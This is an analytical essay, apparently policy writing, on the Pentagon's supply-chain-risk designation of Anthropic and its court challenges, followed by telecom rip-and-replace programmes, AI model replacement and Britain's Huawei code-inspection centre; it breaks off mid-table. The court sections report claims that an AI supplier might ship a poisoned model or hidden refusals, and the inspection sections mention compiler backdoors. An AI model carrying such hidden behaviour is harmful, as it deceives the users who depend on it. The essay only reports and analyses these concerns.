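Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

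In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

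Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal decisions followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with worries about the consequences of working with it.

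### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers more agencies and more kinds of technology.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2018 Act |
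|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | The Defense Secretary | The head of a federal agency |
| Whose conduct matters? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What must officials do first? | Put their reasons in writing and notify Congress | Put their reasons in writing and let the supplier respond, unless the matter is urgent |
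| Which court reviews it? | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| What happened to Anthropic? | The judge set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion |

Under the 2018 Act, the person must also be acting in a way that could "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information it holds. Both laws require officials to find that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The outcome depended heavily on the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate".

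### Judge Lin's ruling under the older law

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. A supplier isn't an adversary just because it openly insists on a contract term, even if that might make it difficult to deal with.

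She then examined the Pentagon's evidence, which was mainly a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. By the end of the case, the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the question of whether the company could be trusted.

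Lin also found that officials had skipped the law's safeguards. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had written the assessment. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his description of an unacceptable threat.

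On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court's majority

The exclusion under the 2018 Act stayed in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

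Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with Anthropic's own statements that it trains principles and refusals into each Claude model, which shape what the model will and won't do. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority considered this a risk that a person might manipulate a product to deny its function.

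Katsas didn't think that Anthropic's motives mattered. He accepted that they might be noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Evidence that Anthropic has no kill switch didn't change his view, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic will train those too. He also reasoned that Hegseth could break with Anthropic outright instead of slowly investigating each contractor's use of Claude.

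The majority rejected the procedural complaint because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and turned it down in June. The judges thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. They also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition of supply chain risk is narrower. That difference can explain why the two courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The timing fits either court's account, because the sanctions came a day after Amodei's public refusal and on the day of a deadline Hegseth had already set. Michael's memo makes Lin's account the stronger one, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press"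 among the reasons the risk had grown. However, Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its government work, which supports the majority's account.

The majority's strongest point is about reliability, since a maker's good intentions don't help a commander whose software refuses an order. But the two limits in dispute were contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government repeatedly relied on in Lin's court, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude. They show that trained restrictions can get in a government user's way, but they are little evidence of whether Anthropic would turn a contractual dispute into a hidden refusal.

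### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson read the same list of verbs and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" must be read in light of the terms around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. She wrote that the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

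She had signalled this view at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach". Her colleagues were more concerned about the technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

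The wording partly supports both readings. The majority's is favoured by two changes Congress made in 2018: it wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and it added "extract data", which need not involve malice. But every software company decides how its product works and what it will refuse to do. If deciding that counts as manipulating the product to deny its function, nearly every supplier poses a supply chain risk, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing. Under Henderson's reading, those words have some effect.

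The telecom laws don't require proof of bad intent because it is hard to obtain. Henderson's test need not require it either, since the Act is about risk, and an agency could show a risk of deceptive conduct without proving that a supplier had deceived anyone. Governments pointed to a foreign state that could compel Huawei to cooperate in secret. The Pentagon pointed to no such state behind Anthropic, and most of its case for expecting deception rested on the company's behaviour in a contract dispute.

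### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when his article appeared on 20 November. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands, whatever happens to Lin's ruling.

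### When the risk is a usage limit

Nobody in these cases disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. The supply chain laws also let the Pentagon keep Claude out of the products that other contractors sell to it. The government says it needed that power because Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors. This is a real gap, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to handle unsuitable subcontractors, and the Pentagon never explained why those would not be enough.

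The telecom laws exist largely because an operator can't see what Beijing might order Huawei to do. An AI supplier's usage limits are written into the contract, so a buyer can read them and choose another supplier. Treating those limits as a security risk applies laws meant for hidden threats to terms the supplier has disclosed.

The designation also becomes a bargaining tool. Huawei could not escape its ban by signing anything, because the objection was to Chinese law, whereas Hegseth told Anthropic which term it had to accept to avoid the designation. In Lin's court, however, the government's lawyers said that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have been enough. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If signing would have removed the danger, the label was a penalty for holding out in a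 negotiation, and if it would not have, the refusal does little to explain why Anthropic was dangerous and its competitors were not. The Pentagon's best answer is that a supplier willing to accept every lawful use has less reason to interfere later, but that is a guess about the company's character and has little to do with its technology.

An American company has stronger constitutional protection than most foreign suppliers. Lin suggested that Congress left the usual hearings out of section 3252 because it expected the targets to be foreign adversaries, who generally lack such rights. Anthropic won in California on the basis of those rights, but the judges in Washington did not stop the exclusion and treated a hearing after the decision as sufficient.

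The ruling affects every company that sells AI to the government, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. Suppliers may also become less candid. Part of the case against Anthropic was that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but the question still went into the memo that declared Anthropic a threat. A supplier that doubts whether its model is safe for a particular mission now has a reason not to tell the Pentagon, which would be worse off for not knowing.

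## Removing equipment that is already installed

A ban on new purchases leaves the old equipment running, so a government that considers it dangerous also has to get it removed. The telecom industry calls this "rip and replace" because the banned vendor's equipment is taken out and another vendor's is installed, often with public money. Small American phone companies have been removing Huawei and ZTE equipment since 2022, and by June 2026 they had finished fewer than half of their projects. For AI, the Pentagon gave its offices 30 days to remove DeepSeek's products and up to 180 days to remove Claude.

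### The American reimbursement programme

Congress created the programme in March 2020, in the law that required the FCC to publish its Covered List. It repays carriers, nearly all of them with two million customers or fewer, for the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. That September, the FCC used the carriers' own figures to estimate the total at about $1.8 billion. By the time applications closed in January 2022, carriers had requested $5.6 billion. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) called the increase "patriotic grift", but the FCC accepted most of the increase after checking the applications.

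| | Amount |
|---|---|
| FCC estimate, 2020 | $1.8 billion |
| Applications, January 2022 | $5.6 billion |
| Costs the FCC approved, July 2022 | $4.98 billion |
| First appropriation by Congress | $1.9 billion |
| Treasury loan, March 2025 | $3.08 billion |
| Claims approved for payment by 29 May 2026 | $1.49 billion |

The approved costs came to $4.98 billion, 2.6 times the first appropriation. The FCC gave small carriers priority and promised each of them 39.5 percent of its approved costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). These carriers accounted for $4.70 billion of the total. They numbered 85 and filed 126 applications, so the approved costs averaged about $37 million per application and $55 million per carrier.

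Congress filled the gap in December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised the small carriers' funding to 100 percent a month later. The auction, in June 2026, brought in $3.572 billion, and on 4 September the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan. Congress avoided a second appropriation, but the government still bore the cost, because auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

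The FCC counted 30 finished projects in November 2024, but its *Seventh Report to Congress* listed only 13 in December 2025. The count probably fell because carriers that had certified their work before the new funding arrived had to certify it again, as the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026) explains. By 15 June 2026 the count had risen to 53 of 126, or 42 percent, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The agency reports to Congress every 180 days, so the next count is due in mid-December.

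These figures count applications, and one Colorado carrier, Viaero, holds 22 of them. It asked for more time on all 22 and promised to remove its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026. A single company could therefore change the national figure by 17 percentage points.

### Why the work is slow

For the first three years, the main obstacle was a lack of money. Each carrier was supposed to finish within a year of receiving its first payment, but the funding covered only 39.5 percent of the cost, so carriers had to borrow the rest, stop partway or wait. By November 2024 the FCC had granted 118 extensions because of the shortfall. Prices rose in the meantime, but the carriers' estimates were still based on 2021 costs.

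Money cannot be the whole explanation, though. By the end of May 2026, a year after the small carriers received full funding, the FCC had approved claims worth less than Congress had originally provided. Some of this is due to paperwork, because carriers have to support each claim with invoices and the FCC had received 57,743 claims. But in their latest updates, 35 percent of carriers also reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15 percent lacked workers, 15 percent blamed the weather and 11 percent were having trouble with permits or access to sites.

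On 1 May the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months to remove and replace their equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), half of them cited supply problems and seven cited permits. One operator had to move a migratory bird's nest from a pole. Another, in Alaska, sent materials by barge and then by helicopter because no road reached its sites.

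The FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes how a few missing parts can delay a network. Northern Michigan University had no steel for its last three towers. Gogo, which connects business jets to the internet, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it must switch the whole country over at once. Its supplier's software was many months late. Viaero could not start work at a site until every part had arrived. It was waiting for power distribution units, which it said were scarce because companies building AI data centres were buying them.

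The FCC said in May that it expected to grant no more extensions, but it granted four in June (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*) and four more in September. The September notice, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026), reports that one carrier blamed data-centre construction for a wait of up to 12 months for core equipment. That carrier's deadline is now March 2027, while most of the other small carriers with extensions had until 8 November 2026.

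The count of finished projects understates the gain in security, because an application stays open until the replacement network is complete, even if all the Chinese equipment is already gone. Nemont, a cooperative in Montana, had removed and disposed of all its Chinese equipment before it finished installing the replacements. Advantage Cellular had also removed all of its Chinese equipment and was waiting for the last three pieces of new equipment.

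### Checking that the equipment is gone

After a carrier certifies that it has finished replacing its equipment, it has 120 days to file its remaining claims and another 60 to account for the money. An inspector visits to confirm that the carrier has destroyed the old equipment. The carrier must keep its records for ten years, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). By June 2026, carriers had completed all these steps for only 12 of the 126 applications.

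Some equipment goes missing even though it is physical and inspectors are paid to check it. Texas 10, a small broadband company, certified that it had removed and disposed of everything, although it had lost some of the equipment and could not confirm what had happened to it. The company had not asked for money for the lost items, and it paid $10,000 to settle the case, according to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026). It never replaced its network and expects to close by the end of 2026. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 for a similar lapse. Lost equipment in a warehouse can't be used to spy on anyone unless somebody reconnects it, but these cases show that the programme relies heavily on carriers knowing what they own.

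### Britain's longer deadline

Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, but no comparable reimbursement fund. In July 2020 Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the restrictions and the ban together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The long deadline reduced the cost because operators could replace much of the equipment when it was due for renewal. With a shorter deadline, the ban would have been more expensive than its wording suggests, because removing Huawei's 5G radios often meant removing its 4G radios too. Early 5G networks relied on 4G equipment, and operators generally needed both from the same vendor.

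The interim deadlines that ministers postponed in 2022 included the one for removing Huawei gear from the core network, which BT had said it might miss because of Covid lockdowns. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports that they moved it from January to December 2023. BT also missed the new date, for a small part of its traffic.

With about a year left, the public cannot tell whether operators will meet the final deadline. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the telecom regulator, whether the four large operators had complied with each stage. Ofcom replied that it reports on their progress to ministers but holds no findings on compliance, and referred the question to the responsible ministry (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The American programme has a poor record on deadlines, but anyone can read the carriers' quarterly updates.

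There is only weak evidence that removing Huawei's equipment has made British networks worse. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, quotes median 5G speeds of 115 megabits per second in London and 185 in Glasgow. But the person blaming the removal runs a company that installs signal boosters, and operators in Glasgow are under the same order.

### Germany's agreement and the European limit

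Germany negotiated contracts with its mobile operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, which its interior ministry announced in July 2024. The operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks, but the antennas and base stations can stay.

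This is much cheaper than sending crews to every mast, and it covers the systems from which someone could reconfigure thousands of sites at once. However, Huawei base stations still run Huawei's software and need its updates, so Germany has reduced its exposure without ending it. The government may no longer be satisfied with that. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that it would replace Chinese components wherever possible and allow none in 6G networks.

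The 36-month limit in the European Commission's draft would be stricter because it also covers parts of the radio network. Member states want the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters.

Operators had put a figure on their objections long before the draft. In 2019 their trade association, the GSMA, estimated that excluding Huawei and ZTE would add €55 billion to the cost of European 5G and delay it by 18 months. The same year Strand Consult, a Danish firm that favours removal, put the cost of replacing the Chinese equipment at about $3.5 billion. The estimates differ because the GSMA, whose members include Huawei, counted the higher prices operators would pay with fewer vendors competing, while Strand left out old equipment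 that operators would have replaced anyway. A short deadline pushes the true cost towards the GSMA's estimate, because operators must discard newer equipment and all buy from the same few vendors at once.

The American record also suggests that 36 months is optimistic. Four years after the FCC approved their applications, small carriers had finished the work covered by 42 percent of them. Large European operators have more staff and bargaining power, and most would not spend years waiting for Congress, but they also have far more sites.

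### G42 and access to American chips

The American government has also persuaded a foreign AI company to give up Huawei equipment without paying the company to remove it. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and develops AI models, had used Huawei equipment. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials worried that advanced chips or know-how sold to G42 might reach China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

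In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The New York Times reported that the arrangement, which the two companies had worked out with the American government, included a commitment to remove Chinese equipment from G42's operations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

The United States had earlier tried and failed to get the UAE to remove Huawei from its national mobile networks as a condition of buying F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing cost and limits on its sovereignty. G42's equipment was probably much easier to replace because it was in data centres rather than on masts across the country. G42 also needed American chips for its main business.

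The G42 deal shows that access to technology can replace a subsidy when the buyer has no good alternative to that technology. The removal is harder to check than under the American programme, because no regulator publishes quarterly updates on what G42 has removed. The deal also made G42 more dependent on American suppliers, so the UAE has exchanged possible influence by the Chinese government for possible influence by the American government.

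### Swapping a model behind an interface

Customers usually reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Many AI developers use similar formats. DeepSeek designed its API to be compatible with OpenAI's, so a programmer can switch a simple application without the physical work of replacing equipment on a cell tower, by changing a web address, an access key and the name of the model.

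Testing takes longer because two models given the same instructions may format their answers differently, make different mistakes or refuse different requests. If the application lets the model use other software, a small difference in behaviour can break the application. A version that the customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples, usually stays with the provider. The customer can reuse the examples but must pay to train the new model on them and then check the result.

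Many customers get practice at replacing models because developers retire old ones. In April 2025 OpenAI gave programmers three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. A customer that keeps its own set of test tasks and a contract with a second developer can switch quickly, at a small fraction of a telecom operator's cost of maintaining a second radio network. Replacement is slowest where the model is part of a classified system or a contractor's product, because someone must approve the new model. This may be why the Pentagon allowed six times as long to remove Claude, which it had used for more than a year, as to remove DeepSeek's models.

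### Finding copies and descendants of open weights

Before an organisation can delete a banned open-weight model, it has to decide which models the ban covers. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, which it made by training models from Alibaba and the American company Meta on R1's answers. A month later, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. An order to remove "DeepSeek models" could plausibly cover all of these or only some. Such an order is even harder to apply when another company uses R1's answers to train its own model.

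Several methods can help to trace a model:

- A digital fingerprint of the file identifies an exact copy, but changing a single number defeats it.
- Labels on download sites often name the model that a developer started from, but the developer writes the label.
- Comparing the weights themselves can reveal shared ancestry, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. This requires access to both files.
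- Comparing the answers of two models works from outside, but similar answers may only mean that both learned from similar data.

Comparing two models' weights to determine whether one was built on the other can give uncertain results. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of an Alibaba model. It found a correlation of 0.927 in one statistical pattern and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained the model itself. The question had no agreed answer even though both models' weights were public. A model trained only on another model's answers is harder to detect, since the two may share no weights.

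Texas 10 lost track of equipment that it had bought, installed and listed in an application for federal money. A company is much more likely to lose track of a model file that any employee can download for free. But a forgotten copy does no harm unless someone runs it, so an inventory of running models matters more than a search of every disk. The inventory also has to cover models inside products bought from other companies.

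### Leaving a cloud provider

Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch providers in a year. Providers used to charge departing customers for moving their data out, which at Amazon's list prices cost somewhat over $50,000 for a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped those fees in 2024, and the European Union's Data Act bans charges for switching after 12 January 2027. The Act also limits the notice period to two months and the transition that follows to 30 days, though a provider can extend the transition to as long as seven months if moving faster is technically unfeasible.

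Whatever the law requires, engineers must still adapt an application built on one provider's database, login system and AI tools to work with another's, and they may need to keep both versions running until the new one works. A customer that trains large models must also find a provider with enough chips. Government agencies have even fewer providers to choose from, because their data may go only to clouds that have passed a security review.

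### Replacing chips and the software written for them

China has already tried a form of rip and replace on AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Like Britain, China was strictest where replacement was cheapest, since an unfinished data centre has no customers to disconnect and little software to rewrite.

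How hard it is to change chips depends on what they are used for. Running a finished model on a different maker's chips can take days, as quick moves between Chinese and American hardware have shown. Training a new model on them is much harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and engineers have tuned the software to one maker's hardware. In 2025, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, and the release slipped by months.

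Chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than mobile network equipment. Large cloud companies expect to use a server for about five or six years, so if a government banned only new purchases, most of the old chips would be retired within that time at little extra cost. Forcing them out earlier would mean paying for replacements while every other data centre is also trying to buy chips. Rural phone companies already face a similar problem, as they are waiting behind data centres for power equipment.

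## The British centre that inspected Huawei's code

Removing equipment is slow and expensive, so governments would usually prefer to keep it and check that it is safe. Britain tried this with Huawei for more than a decade. From November 2010, specialists at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined the source code of the Huawei products that British operators used, and officials published yearly reports on the results from 2015 to 2021. The officials considered this arguably the toughest oversight of its kind in the world, but for years the inspectors could not prove that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

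### A Huawei company under government direction

Huawei owned and funded the centre. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, decided which products mattered to national security and therefore needed examining. From 2016, GCHQ worked through its new public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). As of 2020, Huawei was the only vendor with which the NCSC had agreed a vendor-specific strategy for managing risk.

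In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's employees were vouching for Huawei's products, and wanted GCHQ staff to do the inspections instead. The government's national security adviser preferred to keep the inspectors on Huawei's payroll so that they would have full access to its code and engineers. But he recommended a board to supervise them, and it began work in 2014, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*.

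Ciaran Martin of GCHQ, later the first head of the NCSC, chaired the board. His deputy was a senior Huawei executive, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and operators such as BT and Vodafone. If the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. They approved the later reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives accepted the criticism in them.

Huawei and GCHQ also chose the centre's director together. In the competition that ended in early 2015, they agreed on three candidates, whom Martin interviewed alongside GCHQ's technical director for cyber security and Huawei's global cyber security officer. The winner, David Pollington of Microsoft, then flew to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify his appointment, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2016*.

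Every inspector needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, usually after about six months. The requirement kept the centre small. Between April and December 2015, the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one of them then withdrew. The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019.

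Auditors from Ernst & Young, who also held the clearance, checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere through the centre's budget, hiring, choice of products or reports. The government paid for this audit, and the NCSC separately reviewed the quality of the inspections. The auditors found only minor lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did.

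The centre's independence still depended on Huawei's permission. The director could hire and spend only under a letter of authority from the company. The letter expired on 20 December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. A contractual matter that the board did not describe also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what the centre examined that year.

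### From selection to report

Inspections started with operators' plans, such as installing a new Huawei base station. The operators, the NCSC and the centre ranked the products on their list by risk, and one of the NCSC's technical directors approved each year's programme. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

Because the programme followed the operators' commercial timetable, customers might already be using a product before the centre examined it. In 2019 an MP asked about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had deployed it. The minister replied that it was commercially sensitive to say which equipment the centre had examined (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

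Once the base station was on the programme, Huawei had to deliver the hardware and code within 12 weeks. In 2019, it missed the agreed deadlines for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. After delivery, the inspectors scanned the whole product with automated tools because it was too large to analyse unaided. They examined most products separately, but each year they also studied a few as part of an operator's network.

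When the inspectors found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen at the same time. The NCSC assessed the danger to the country, the operators had to protect their networks, and Huawei had to fix the flaw. Telling Huawei was risky because the company learned of a hole in British networks before anyone had closed it. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. China's 2021 rule on reporting flaws to the state has probably increased the risk of telling Huawei.

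The board could not tell operators what to buy. In one case, the inspectors had trouble evaluating a system for handling text messages, but the operator installed it anyway, expecting to switch later to a version the inspectors could evaluate. The operator had not switched by July 2018, when the board published the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

Officials had more influence when a flaw was urgent. In 2019 the inspectors found critical vulnerabilities in code that handled messages from users in fixed-line network equipment. Operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei issued a patch on time, but its engineers had added a command that turned off some of the product's other defences. The NCSC told the company to rewrite the message-handling code and redesign the product's security. Huawei had removed all the vulnerabilities by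 the end of 2020, although it had rewritten only some of the code.

### Binary equivalence

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a base station runs. Source code is much easier to inspect than a binary, but inspecting it is little use if the vendor built the binary from different code. Binary equivalence is proof that the software running in a product came from the source code that the inspectors examined. To establish it:

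1. Huawei gives the inspectors all of the product's source code and the tools, settings and scripts that turn it into a binary.
2. The inspectors build the product themselves in Banbury.
3. They compare the result with the binary that Huawei released for general sale from China.
4. They explain any differences. Some are harmless, such as a record of when each binary was built, so the two files need not be identical.
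5. They check that operators have installed the same release.

The centre first tried this in 2011 but did not have all the code, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the parts for the features British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply everything, and it finished the following year, three months ahead of the deadline. All the new packages contained more code than before.

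The inspectors then discovered that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products. Its engineers built them on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that still held code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were non-deterministic, so the same source could produce a different binary each time. The output of some build tools also depended on the machine's settings, and components with the same version number could contain different code. The inspectors therefore couldn't easily tell whether a mismatch came from a hidden addition or from these ordinary inconsistencies.

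The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. The two sides then worked on four trial products. By mid-2018 they could repeatedly build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their software. In the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the board doubted that the exercise was worth continuing until Huawei had rebuilt its whole process.

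The exercise continued, and by the time of the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the inspectors had verified eight product builds. Huawei promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But Huawei still treated the work as a special project for one country, and the NCSC doubted that the effort would last.

A match shows only that the inspectors examined the right code. That code may still have many security flaws or contain a backdoor that they missed. The build tools are another weak point. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone could rig a compiler to insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. The centre relied on a build process that Huawei had designed. Inspectors of AI models would similarly have to prove that the model they tested was the one customers were using.

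### The code in Huawei's base stations

The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. In 2019 it completed 42 evaluations and reported significantly more flaws. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few especially badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

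The most detailed evidence comes from a comparison of two successive software releases for Huawei's 4G base station. Huawei intended the second to include its security improvements. The inspectors looked at how each release used OpenSSL, a free, widely used code library for encrypting connections. A well-run product needs very few copies of such a library, because engineers must find and update every copy to fix a flaw.

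The first release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies, in 14 versions. The second had only six full copies and 17 partial ones. But it still contained fragments of ten old versions, and appeared to include code affected by ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

The inspectors also counted how often the software on one of the base station's public-facing circuit boards used unsafe memory functions, which copy data without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it. Data that doesn't fit can overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use that to crash the equipment or take control of it. Safer versions check the size first, and Huawei's own rules required programmers to use them.

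| Type of function | What it does | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
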